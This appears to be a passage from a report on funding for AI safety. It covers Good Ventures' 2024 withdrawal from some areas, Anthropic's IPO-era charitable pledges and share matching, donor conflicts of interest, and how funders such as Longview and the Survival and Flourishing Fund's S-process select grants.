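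No one seems to have published a survey of how much catastrophic risk interests a representative sample of wealthy donors. General surveys of affluent households usually group gifts into broad categories such as education, health and religion, so a donation for AI safety would be hard to identify. Claims that wealthy people are becoming more interested in the cause, or are put off by it, therefore rest on what advisers and fundraisers hear from the people they meet.

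### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

The clearest case of a donor's limits affecting the whole field came in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas within its existing causes and, for the time being, stop expanding into new ones. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of its grantmaking in any one cause. The foundation stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

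The foundation explained that fast expansion had overstretched its leaders, because each new cause took up a lot of their time. They wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. The foundation accepted that it was very likely "leaving significant opportunities for impact on the table", and hoped other donors would take up some of them.

Good Ventures published no list of the areas it declined to fund. Berger named research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. People who followed the grants also listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Most of these areas lie outside existential risk, but they show how one donor's choice affects several fields.

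The sums were small for Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by over 50% in 2025 to more than $1 billion, so it was probably around $650 million to $700 million from all donors in 2024. Five per cent of that is about $35 million, and Good Ventures' part would have been smaller.

For the people affected, the foundation's share of their own budget mattered far more. Suppose a donor supplies a share *s* of a small field's money and then leaves, and other funders replace a fraction *f* of what it gave. The field keeps

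1 − *s*(1 − *f*)

of its budget. If the donor supplied 80% and others replace a quarter of that, the field keeps only 40%. If the donor had supplied 20%, the field would keep 85%. The departing donor can be equally reasonable in both cases, but in the first most of the staff will probably lose their jobs.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. McCaleb's Navigation Fund promised to sustain the group's insect welfare work through 2026, but several months after the announcement, the group's other invertebrate and wild animal projects still had no secure funding.

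The effects also went beyond the areas Good Ventures left. Berger said Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might use up the donors' limited attention. Staff and grantees had to guess which subjects those were, and some probably avoided anything that looked risky. Moskovitz accepted others' accounts of this chilling effect but said he had not intended it.

### Moskovitz's defence

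Moskovitz defended the decision at length in public. Critics assumed he was protecting his reputation, which he called too narrow an explanation. He felt limited less by money, which had come to seem almost unlimited, than by "energy, attention, stress, political influence." Any grant could require him to explain it, answer complaints or deal with its political consequences. He was willing to do that for work he strongly believed in, but insect welfare was his example of work he had thought about for a long time without becoming convinced.

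Moskovitz also doubted that delegation could solve the problem. He didn't want to find a person he loathed on a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". In 2019 the couple funded a group that later, for reasons unrelated to the grant, supported Chesa Boudin, then San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him anyway, and a public statement did little to change their minds. He had once suggested giving a permanent endowment to an independent fund, which could make grants he wouldn't make himself, but his team persuaded him that people would still hold him responsible for them.

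Moskovitz thought research on AI consciousness would encourage people to think of AI risk as something from a film about killer robots, which would make other safety work harder to explain. He said the subject deserved moral concern and hoped a different funder would take it on.

Habryka was Moskovitz's most persistent critic. He argued that unusual subjects had attracted thoughtful people to the field, including Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb, and that dropping those subjects could drive such people away. He thought the new policy worked more like a blacklist than a change of priorities. Habryka had a personal interest in the matter, because Open Philanthropy had refused to fund some of his projects, including one meant to bring in more donors. Moskovitz largely agreed with him about efforts to bring in donors. He regretted that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged them, and accepted a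 good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

Moskovitz is right that a donor can't owe everyone a grant, and that someone who will be held responsible for a project may refuse to fund it. His defence of secrecy is weaker. He chose to say little about individual decisions because critics used each detail for further attacks. But a foundation that wants other donors to take over needs to tell them what it has stopped funding, and several people asked for a list for that reason.

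Good Ventures has since relaxed some of these limits. By October 2025 it was willing to consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds again, along with more right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future. Other donors had not fully replaced its funding in the meantime, though some work on digital minds had found new funding. Longview had set up a private fund for the subject, and Macroscopic counts the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. Coefficient Giving's team for working with other donors grew from two people to ten in 2025.

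### What Tallinn and the Schmidts prefer

Tallinn's published priorities lean more towards restricting AI. Manifund lists certification for data centres, speed limits on development, liability laws, labelling rules, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. He also wants to support controls built into computer hardware and positive uses of AI, such as tools that improve human thinking or healthcare.

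Tallinn has pledged money for one form of outside control: inspections between leading AI companies, which would look for security risks before a model's release. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize for starting them. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If others give $10 million, the prize reaches its $20 million maximum.

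Tallinn's share of the fund's main round is about 2% of what Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026, so his refusals matter less to most groups than Moskovitz's. But for an organisation that campaigns to restrict AI companies, he may be one of very few large donors who share its goal.

In 2026 the company that runs Tallinn's fund said it would not work with people whose messages advocate violence, or recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. It declined to process some applications that its evaluators had recommended. Moskovitz joined Tallinn for the first time in that funding round, so the field's two largest identifiable donors now share a channel with the same restrictions. The timing alone doesn't show that either donor asked for them.

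Schmidt Sciences favours academic research and generally accepts proposals only during an open call. Its 2026 call on the safety of interacting AI systems, run with Google DeepMind and others, offered awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. This can suit a university laboratory, but a campaign group or a new nonprofit without academic staff has little to apply for.

There is a good argument for this preference. Campos and Schiff point out that much AI safety research appears on forums without formal peer review, and that the field has often funded people without the usual credentials. Universities offer more outside checks, though they tend to move slowly. Schmidt Sciences has also been slow. It planned to decide on two of its three 2026 calls over the summer, but by 1 November it had announced no winners. Michael Belinsky, who led its AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation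 in July, and the Schmidt Sciences website still listed no successor.

### The Navigation Fund's missing $20 million

McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, launched the Navigation Fund in November 2023. Its website listed AI safety alongside farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science and climate change. That year a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, advertised for someone to lead "the distribution of $20M annually for AI safety", at a starting salary of $200,000.

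Manifund reports that the $20 million plan apparently did not materialise and is no longer on the fund's website. If the plan had gone ahead, the fund would have been the fifth-largest of those with a 2025 figure in Manifund's table, and would have given the field twice as much as Schmidt Sciences did.

Confusion over what the fund had promised may have been part of the problem. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *The Navigation Fund*, gives $20 million a year as the fund's target for all its causes together. If that was the plan, the notice overstated the AI budget, and the fund may have kept its overall promise while giving AI little or nothing.

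A shortage of cash is unlikely to explain it. Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings, lists a Navigation Charitable Fund in Berkeley with $1.3 billion in assets. Its name and first filing year suggest, but don't prove, that it belongs to McCaleb's operation. The fund made nine grants worth $35.1 million in 2024. Another $20 million a year for AI safety would have been about 1.6% of its assets.

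McCaleb hasn't abandoned the subject altogether. He also founded the Astera Institute, which in this area mainly backs one group, Simplex, which studies how AI models represent the world internally. That support would not have helped an independent researcher who saw the notice in 2023 and hoped to apply for part of the $20 million.

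## Fortunes made in AI companies: pledges, matching and conflicts of interest

The Navigation Fund's $20 million a year would have been a large sum for AI safety in 2023. Staff at one AI company have since pledged about a thousand times as much to charity, though nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

The company is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it sold 956 million shares at $83 each. According to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), the initial share sale was the largest in history and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

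### What the founders, staff and companies have promised

The table values Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83. Its rows range from statements of intent to shares that a foundation already owns, so charities cannot expect to receive the total.

| Source | Size | Value | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares | About $112B | Non-binding pledges |
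| Anthropic's employees | About 242M shares | About $20B | Pledges, number estimated |
| Anthropic's match for employees | More than 550M shares | About $46B | Reserved, due when employees give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847M shares | About $70B | Held by a subsidiary of the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 | About $130B at that time | The foundation's own property |

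The founders' figure comes from an Associated Press report carried by KSL, a Utah broadcaster. It is consistent with the prospectus, the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding from the filing, and the seven holdings total about 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options. At $83 a share, 80% of that is worth $113 billion, or $111 billion after subtracting the 23.6 million shares the founders sold in the IPO.

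However, the founders' pledges are non-binding promises to give the shares away eventually, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The founders would lose little power by keeping these promises. Together they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each can sell or give away up to 98% of his or her ordinary stock without losing a say in how to vote the special share. Each would also still have about $4 billion at the offer price.

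In October, Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. The fund's first priorities have little to do with existential risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund may give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or respond to AI's effects on jobs. The only commitment linked to the fund so far is $200 million for work on those effects, about 0.3% of the fund's value at the offer price. Anthropic had promised that money before it announced the fund.

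Anthropic's board may also choose to add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises by half. The first threshold is $124.50, at which the extra shares would be worth more than $40 billion. When Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* set out the terms in October, Anthropic had not yet explained who would govern the fund, who could apply or when it would pay out. Until it does, charities can't sensibly budget for this money.

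Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will serve public purposes, counting the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee programme. The amounts in the table total about 3.0 billion shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* puts the company's share count before the flotation at 16.9 billion, so that total is nearly 18% of the shares. Gifts that employees have already made, newer pledges and rounding could explain the difference.

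In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), announced that the company's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the business and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. When OpenAI completed its restructuring the next month, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion.

The foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September 2026, only about 0.15% of what its stake was worth a year earlier. The 5% minimum payout for private foundations would be $6.5 billion a year on a stake of that size. Still, Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder in the field.

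### How the match works

Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. The match is three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. Protos reports that the lower rate applies to anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024.

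If an early employee gives 100,000 shares at $83 each, the gift is worth $8.3 million. The company adds 300,000 shares worth $24.9 million, so charities get $33.2 million. The same gift from a newer employee is matched one to one, so charities get $16.6 million. An early employee who cares about any charitable cause therefore has a strong reason to give stock through the programme instead of selling it and donating the cash.

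Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated the employees' side at $23 billion and the company's at $53 billion, with the shares at around $95. At that price, $23 billion is about 242 million shares. To see what this implies, write *m* for the part of the reserve that matches gifts at three to one. Employees must then have pledged

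550 million × [*m*/3 + (1 − *m*)]

shares. This comes to 242 million when *m* is 84%. In other words, 462 million of the reserved shares match 154 million from early employees, and the other 88 million match the same number from newer ones.

At the offer price of $83, employees' pledges are worth about $20 billion and the match about $46 billion, for a total of about $66 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes that total by almost $800 million, so if the price fell by half, the total would fall to about $33 billion.

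The estimate of employees' pledges depends heavily on the split between early and newer staff. Employees would have pledged 183 million shares, worth $15 billion at the offer price, if every pledge qualified for a three-to-one match, and 550 million, worth $46 billion, if every pledge qualified for one-to-one. The estimate of the company's contribution is firmer because it is based on the reserve in the prospectus, not on the split.

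About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in the programme. If they made all the pledges, they have promised an average of about $7.6 million each in stock at the offer price, and the company will add about $17 million per participant. Former employees may hold some of the pledges, and a few early staff probably account for much of the total, so the typical participant has probably promised less. Even so, hundreds of people who have never given on this scale could soon give more than $1 million a year and qualify for Longview's full advisory service.

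### From a pledge to a grant

Some Anthropic employees donated shares in August 2026. The company recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter to match them, and paid the match in October with about 28 million shares. The employees must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on the mix of match rates. At the value Anthropic's board used, the employees' and company's shares were together worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion, more than Manifund expects the whole AI safety field to receive in 2026.

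This is the best evidence that the pledges are worth something. But the August match used shares equal to only about 5% of the number the company has reserved, and donations to a charitable account still have to be granted to charities.

Most of the remaining gifts have to wait. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports. This kind of restriction, called a lock-up, usually follows a flotation and stops insiders from selling large amounts of stock at once. The share price can change a lot in the meantime. It rose almost fifteenfold in the twenty months after March 2025, when the equivalent price was $5.61, according to Protos. A return to February 2026's price of $25.91 would cut the value of every pledge in Anthropic stock by more than two thirds.

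Once the lock-up ends, an employee can transfer shares to a charity, and Anthropic adds matching shares, called Class N. These have almost no voting rights, but that shouldn't make them hard to sell. They generally turn into ordinary voting shares when an unconnected buyer acquires them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

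Many of the gifts will probably go to donor-advised funds, because Anthropic works with companies that run them, such as Daffy. Operating charities then get nothing until the employee recommends a grant.

The incentives are much weaker at this last step, because the employee has already taken the tax deduction and secured the company's match, and faces no deadline. Someone who works long hours at a fast-growing company could easily leave the money in the account for years. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expects the opposite, because people who work in AI can already see its effects and are giving now. He may be right, though he has a commercial interest because Daffy sells these accounts.

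### How far to discount the headlines

The best-known precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, reviewed the first American signatories. It judged that eight of the 22 who had died had kept the promise, and that Laura and John Arnold were the only living signatories who had.

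Eight out of 22 is 36%, a rate that would reduce the Anthropic founders' $112 billion to about $41 billion. The comparison is rough because the sample is small, some estates take years to settle, and a signatory who gave away 45% of a fortune counts as having failed. On the other hand, the Giving Pledge asks for half and the Anthropic founders have promised 80%, which is harder to reach if the fortune keeps growing. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thought the sense of danger around AI should make these donors move faster.

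Employees' pledges should be discounted less than the founders', because an employee who doesn't give also loses the match. An early employee who keeps a share gives up the power to direct three more.

Donor-advised funds pay out nearly 24% of their assets a year on average, and private foundations about 8%, according to the Congressional Research Service. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose all $76 billion of TechCrunch's estimate reaches such accounts, they pay out 25% in the first year, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. The field would get $1.9 billion, about as much as Manifund expects it to receive from all donors in 2026.

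The result changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Share price | Pledges kept | Value given | Paid out in the first year | Part going to AI safety | Money for AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $95 | All | $76B | 25% | 10% | $1.9B |
| $83 | All | $66B | 25% | 10% | $1.6B |
| $83 | 36% | $24B | 25% | 10% | $0.6B |
| $83 | All | $66B | 8% | 10% | $0.5B |
| $83 | All | $66B | 25% | 35% | $5.8B |
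| $41.50 | 36% | $12B | 8% | 10% | $0.1B |

The 35% in the fifth row is roughly the largest share of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total that could have gone to AI. The last row combines every pessimistic assumption, and even then the field would gain about a sixth of what it received in 2025. The rows in between are more likely, but none is certain enough for a charity to hire staff based on it.

All six rows cover only the first year. If accounts pay out a quarter of what is left each year, with no new gifts and no investment growth, the $1.9 billion in the first row falls to $1.4 billion in the second year and $1.1 billion in the third.

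### What employees want to fund

The share that goes to AI safety is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because there seems to be no published survey of what Anthropic's staff plan to support. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest the money will mostly go to groups connected with effective altruism and to AI safety research. These categories overlap, but effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, spent less than half its money on catastrophic risks in 2025.

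The founders have long thought about how to give. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, recalled that when he and Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. But the seven founders may not all give like typical effective altruists. At least one also plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings scheme for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

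Charities working on other causes are already preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the cheap mobile phones that recipients need. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals. But he has met only a couple of Anthropic employees, and thinks relationships with their philanthropic advisers may matter more.

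The figure could reasonably be well above or below a tenth. Many employees know AI safety researchers personally and can judge their work better than most donors can. Some may prefer to give their money to something else because they feel they already spend their working lives on AI safety.

### Ransohoff's estimate and its sceptics

In the best-known estimate, published in a May 2026 blog post, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that fortunes made in AI companies could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to philanthropy. The lower figure is more than four times the total Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

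Ransohoff started from the valuations of leading American AI companies and counted what people intend to give, so the estimate assumes that the valuations hold and that donors give what they intend. The first assumption has held so far. Anthropic's funding round that May valued its shares at $58.90, and the offer price was 41% higher.

If everyone in the first table kept every promise, the total would be about $378 billion, using the OpenAI Foundation's value from October 2025. Giving $37 billion a year, the low end of the range, would mean paying out about 10% of that total annually, slightly faster than the average private foundation. Giving $100 billion, the high end, would take 26%, which is faster than the average donor-advised fund. The lower figure is possible if nearly all the promises hold, but the higher one needs more companies, higher valuations or unusually fast spending. The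 OpenAI Foundation and the Public Benefit Fund, the two institutions in the table with the most freedom to pay now, have so far paid out very little.

Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, doubts that the money will reach projects so easily. "That's not an automatic step," he told the Associated Press. Other sceptics point to high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. KBBI reports that the Nasdaq index fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut.

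AI safety could gain a lot of money even if total giving falls far short of the estimate. Five per cent of Ransohoff's lower figure, $37 billion a year, would equal the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. If the true total were a tenth of that figure and AI safety received a tenth of it, the field would still gain $370 million a year, though whether it could use the money well is a separate question. Established funders are already acting on the expectation of new money. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion partly because it expects "considerably more future funding for this kind of work".

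### Conflicts of interest

A donor who holds AI shares has more to give when AI companies do well. Some AI safety work could hurt those companies, for example by winning strict liability laws or a pause in the training of advanced models, or by publishing a damaging report on one company's products. If a new law cut Anthropic's share price by 30%, the employees' pledges and the match would lose about $20 billion in value. A group seeking money from these donors to campaign for that law would be asking them to help reduce both their future giving and their personal wealth.

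This conflict of interest can affect the field without anyone giving an order. A researcher who hopes for a gift may soften a criticism of Anthropic or put off a project on the case for pausing AI development. Philanthropic advisers face the same pressure if most of their new clients work at one company.

Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 had a chilling effect, which is a useful precedent. It is harder to show that AI wealth has had the same effect, because there is no record of the reports people chose not to write.

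The ties also predate the flotation. Tallinn invests in AI companies, and Moskovitz and Tuna had a stake in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who developed Open Philanthropy's AI programme and has since left, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Both sold existing shares at $25.91 each in a sale Anthropic arranged in April 2026, according to Protos. None of this shows that any of them made a bad grant. But people seeking funding for work critical of Anthropic have had few large donors to approach who had no connection with an AI company.

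The best reply is that many of these new donors care about the danger. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and the first risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus is that its own models may behave in harmful ways. Such donors may be glad to fund criticism, and with more than 2,000 of them likely to give, a critic refused by one could try another. This is a good reason to expect money for safety research, but a weaker reason to expect money for a campaign to stop Anthropic's main business. Donors may also have a subtler bias and fund criticism of OpenAI or Google more willingly than criticism of their own employer.

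The two company-linked institutions have a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. A nonprofit that takes money from either institution while evaluating the linked company's models depends financially on the organisation it is supposed to judge.

### Do the responses suffice?

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so they no longer stand to profit from it personally. They haven't said publicly which nonprofit holds the shares, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold any. But if the nonprofit supports the causes they already fund, a higher share price still gives them more to spend on those causes.

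Coefficient Giving goes further by donating AI equity of this kind to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The share price then doesn't affect the AI grant budget, because any gain goes to preventing malaria. Coefficient Giving can't do the same with shares owned by the outside donors it advises, who supplied over $200 million of its giving in 2025 and may well include more AI employees in future.

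Astralis refuses money from AI companies, as METR does. That is a sensible minimum for a group that tests or criticises these companies. But most of the new money will arrive as personal gifts from employees, often through donor-advised funds, and a rule about companies doesn't cover those gifts unless the funder extends it. A donor-advised fund can also pass on a gift without naming the donor, so a grantee may not know that it has taken money made at Anthropic.

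Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company can't use them to fight regulation, though it can still lobby with other money. The rule may also keep the fund from paying groups that lobby for stricter laws.

Two further steps would help more than any of these. Donors could ask the sponsors of their accounts to sell AI shares soon after receiving them, so that their existing charitable money no longer depended on one company's success. Grantees could also count donors whose wealth depends on the same company as a single source. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees already limit how much they take from one source, but a group with a budget of $4 million might take $500,000 from each of five Anthropic employees. Those employees would together supply almost two thirds of its budget, though none would supply more than an eighth.

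## How donors and their advisers select projects

An Anthropic employee with $5 million to give away has to find projects worth funding, usually while doing a demanding job in a different field. The donor can ask an adviser for recommendations, follow the judgments of a panel of evaluators, hand a budget to someone trustworthy, or rely on specialists who investigate each grant.

These methods differ most in how much work goes into each grant. Two weeks of checking adds little to the cost of a $3 million grant but can cost more than a $7,000 grant is worth.

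### Staff investigation at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its staff's research rather than applications, according to Manifund. It also runs open calls. Groups seeking money for training programmes, events or career advice can expect a decision within three months. Applicants to its 2026 biosecurity call, advertised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, first sent an expression of interest of up to 500 words.

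In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to start AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million at the next, and from $20 million to more than $200 million for organisations ready to operate on a large scale. An automatic filter removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that look AI-generated.

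The only estimate of the staff time spent on each grant is an old one, from when Coefficient Giving was still called the Open Philanthropy Project. *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, a forum post, reports a staff member's rough guess of 13 to 75 hours per grant. If an hour of staff time costs $150, then 75 hours cost $11,250, only about 0.3% of the $3.3 million that Coefficient Giving's published AI grants averaged in 2026. Careful investigation is wasteful for very small grants, though, since even 13 hours would cost $1,950, more than a quarter of BlueDot's average grant of $7,300.

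For some causes, staff at Coefficient Giving can compare a grant with a numerical bar. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a letter quoting Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who says its global health and wellbeing teams look for $1,000 of benefit, in the organisation's own units, per dollar spent. By that standard, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing a costly American shipping law ten years early. Economists can estimate what the law costs, but a similar calculation for extinction needs a probability that nobody can check against past cases, so investigators rely far more on their judgement of the people and the plan.

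Even after staff approve a project, the donor can refuse to fund it, and in 2024 Good Ventures refused to fund whole subjects. The method's main weakness is that a project can go unfunded because no investigator has heard of it, it doesn't fit a team's plans, or the couple giving the money doesn't want to be responsible for it.

Other funders with professional staff promise faster decisions. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic invited proposals for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The two funders expected to allocate about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. They asked for an application that takes under an hour and promised a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

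### Longview's advisory service

Longview Philanthropy does much of the same investigation, but each donor decides what to fund. A donor who meets its $100,000 threshold starts with a call to Longview's chief executive or a grantmaker. Longview then suggests grants that suit the donor's interests, country and industry. It has also held dinners and group sessions, including one for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for employees of a technology company in February 2025.

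Donors who don't want to choose individual grants can give to Longview's private Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview's full service for larger donors also includes handling the paperwork and introducing them to other philanthropists.

Longview Philanthropy looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, that need a donor from a particular country or background, or that would benefit from having more donors. It argues that gifts to such projects can be several times as valuable as funding from existing donors.

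The matching example in the first section gives this claim some support. In that example, a $1 million gift from an outside donor was worth $1.4 million. Another $1 million from Good Ventures would have had to go to its next-best project, where it would have been worth $600,000, so the outside gift was 2.3 times as valuable. Larger multiples are possible, but only if the adviser knows what other funders would have done.

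Longview Philanthropy applied two further tests to grants from its public fund, which is closing. It wanted each grantee to have a clear public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors, and to benefit from having broad support. The first test makes sense for a fund with more than 2,000 donors, but it works against projects that are hard to explain, and private donors don't have to apply it.

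Relying on one adviser is risky for a donor. Longview has to keep its donors, so it has a reason to recommend projects they will like, and outsiders can't easily review its private recommendations. A donor giving several million dollars a year could reduce this risk by paying a second person to check a few of the recommendations.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more mathematical method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Part-time evaluators estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each project. The first $50,000 might keep a researcher from leaving, while a fourth $50,000 might only pay for a better office. Each evaluator's estimates for a project form a curve that usually falls as the project receives more money.

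The evaluators discuss the projects and revise their curves. The donor draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values each additional dollar that evaluator directs. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, software uses these curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and the donor can adjust the result before finalizing the grants.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated grants for the fund four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that participants allocate money by taking turns, each giving to whatever they value most at that point.

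Suppose a donor has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $150,000. The applicants are a laboratory, a policy group and a theorist with an unusual idea. The table shows how many points of value per dollar each evaluator assigns to each successive $50,000 an applicant might receive.

| Evaluator and project | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
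| Ana, laboratory | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Ana, policy group | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana, theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, policy group | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, theorist | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Ana starts by giving the laboratory $50,000, which she values at 10 points per dollar. Ben values the laboratory's next $50,000 at only 5, so he gives $50,000 to the theorist, which he values at 9. On their second turns, Ana gives the laboratory another $50,000, at 8, and Ben gives the theorist another $50,000, at 6. Ana then prefers giving $50,000 to the policy group, at 7, to making a third payment to the laboratory, at 5. Ben makes that third payment, at 4. The laboratory ends up with $150,000, the theorist with $100,000 and the policy group with $50,000. The result is the same if Ben goes first.

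If the donor instead averaged the two evaluators' scores and funded the highest averages, the laboratory would still get $150,000, but the policy group would get $100,000 and the theorist only $50,000, because Ana's zeros would halve the theorist's scores. A committee that required both evaluators to agree would give the theorist nothing. Compared with averaging, taking turns therefore favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that several quite like.

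The fund supports both projects with broad appeal and projects favored by a few evaluators. It adds a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of everyone else's, weighted equally. In 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research group with fairly broad support. By contrast, three evaluators in a single track accounted for $1.002 million of the $1.014 million recommended for PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in nature and society, and the six in the main track accounted for the other $12,000.

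A project can lose funding when the donor puts more trust in the evaluator who values it more, even if nobody thinks less of its work. If the donor in the example gives Ana $200,000 to direct and Ben $100,000, each project receives $100,000. The laboratory gets $50,000 less than before, although Ana values it more than Ben does. Ben had provided its third $50,000, but with less money he stops after funding the theorist.

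Evaluators can also game the process, for example by hiding their interest in a project that somebody else will probably fund. Mowshowitz thinks they can't do much of this without it being obvious. The fund's evaluators know one another and want to be invited back, which probably discourages gaming, but a larger platform with more strangers would have less protection.

The curves remain useful after the round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations for funding beyond what Tallinn provided, so other donors can see where more money would go. In the example, a new donor who trusted Ana and had $50,000 would fund the policy group's next step, at 6 points per dollar.

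The fund also tries to bring in other donors. In 2025, about 28% of the recommended money was in matching pledges, which pay out as a project raises money elsewhere. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such a pledge. Matching pledges suit groups that are good at fundraising, but a researcher with no other donors may never collect the full amount.

### The fund's 2026 main round

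Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. It recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations, totalling $63.13 million. Twelve evaluators in three tracks advised the two funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz. Evaluators in the Freedom track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and those in the Fairness track looked for ways to help disadvantaged people. Those in the Main track considered projects of every kind, including these two.

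The total was more than twice the top of the fund's estimate. The fund has exceeded its estimates for years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) show this for the two earliest rounds below.

| Round | Estimate | Recommended | Recommended as a multiple of the top estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
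| Second half of 2023 | $9M–$21M | $21.29M | 1.0 |
| 2024 | $5M–$15M | $19.86M | 1.3 |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.33M | 1.7 |
| 2026 main round | $14M–$28M | $63.13M | 2.3 |

Moskovitz's arrival explains only part of the 2026 gap, because Tallinn's $34.10 million was already above $28 million. The funders can set their budgets after seeing what the evaluators found, and Mowshowitz reports that the opportunities were much better in 2026. The extra money helps applicants, but not expecting it makes planning hard. An organisation that decided not to apply after reading the estimate may have made a mistake.

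The estimates for individual tracks were even less reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated a budget of $10 million to $20 million for the Main track and $2 million to $4 million each for the Fairness and Freedom tracks. The Main track's evaluators recommended $13.49 million, which was within their range. The Fairness evaluators recommended $8.02 million, and the Freedom evaluators recommended $31.22 million, about eight times the top of their range. The simulated average evaluator accounted for the remaining $10.40 million.

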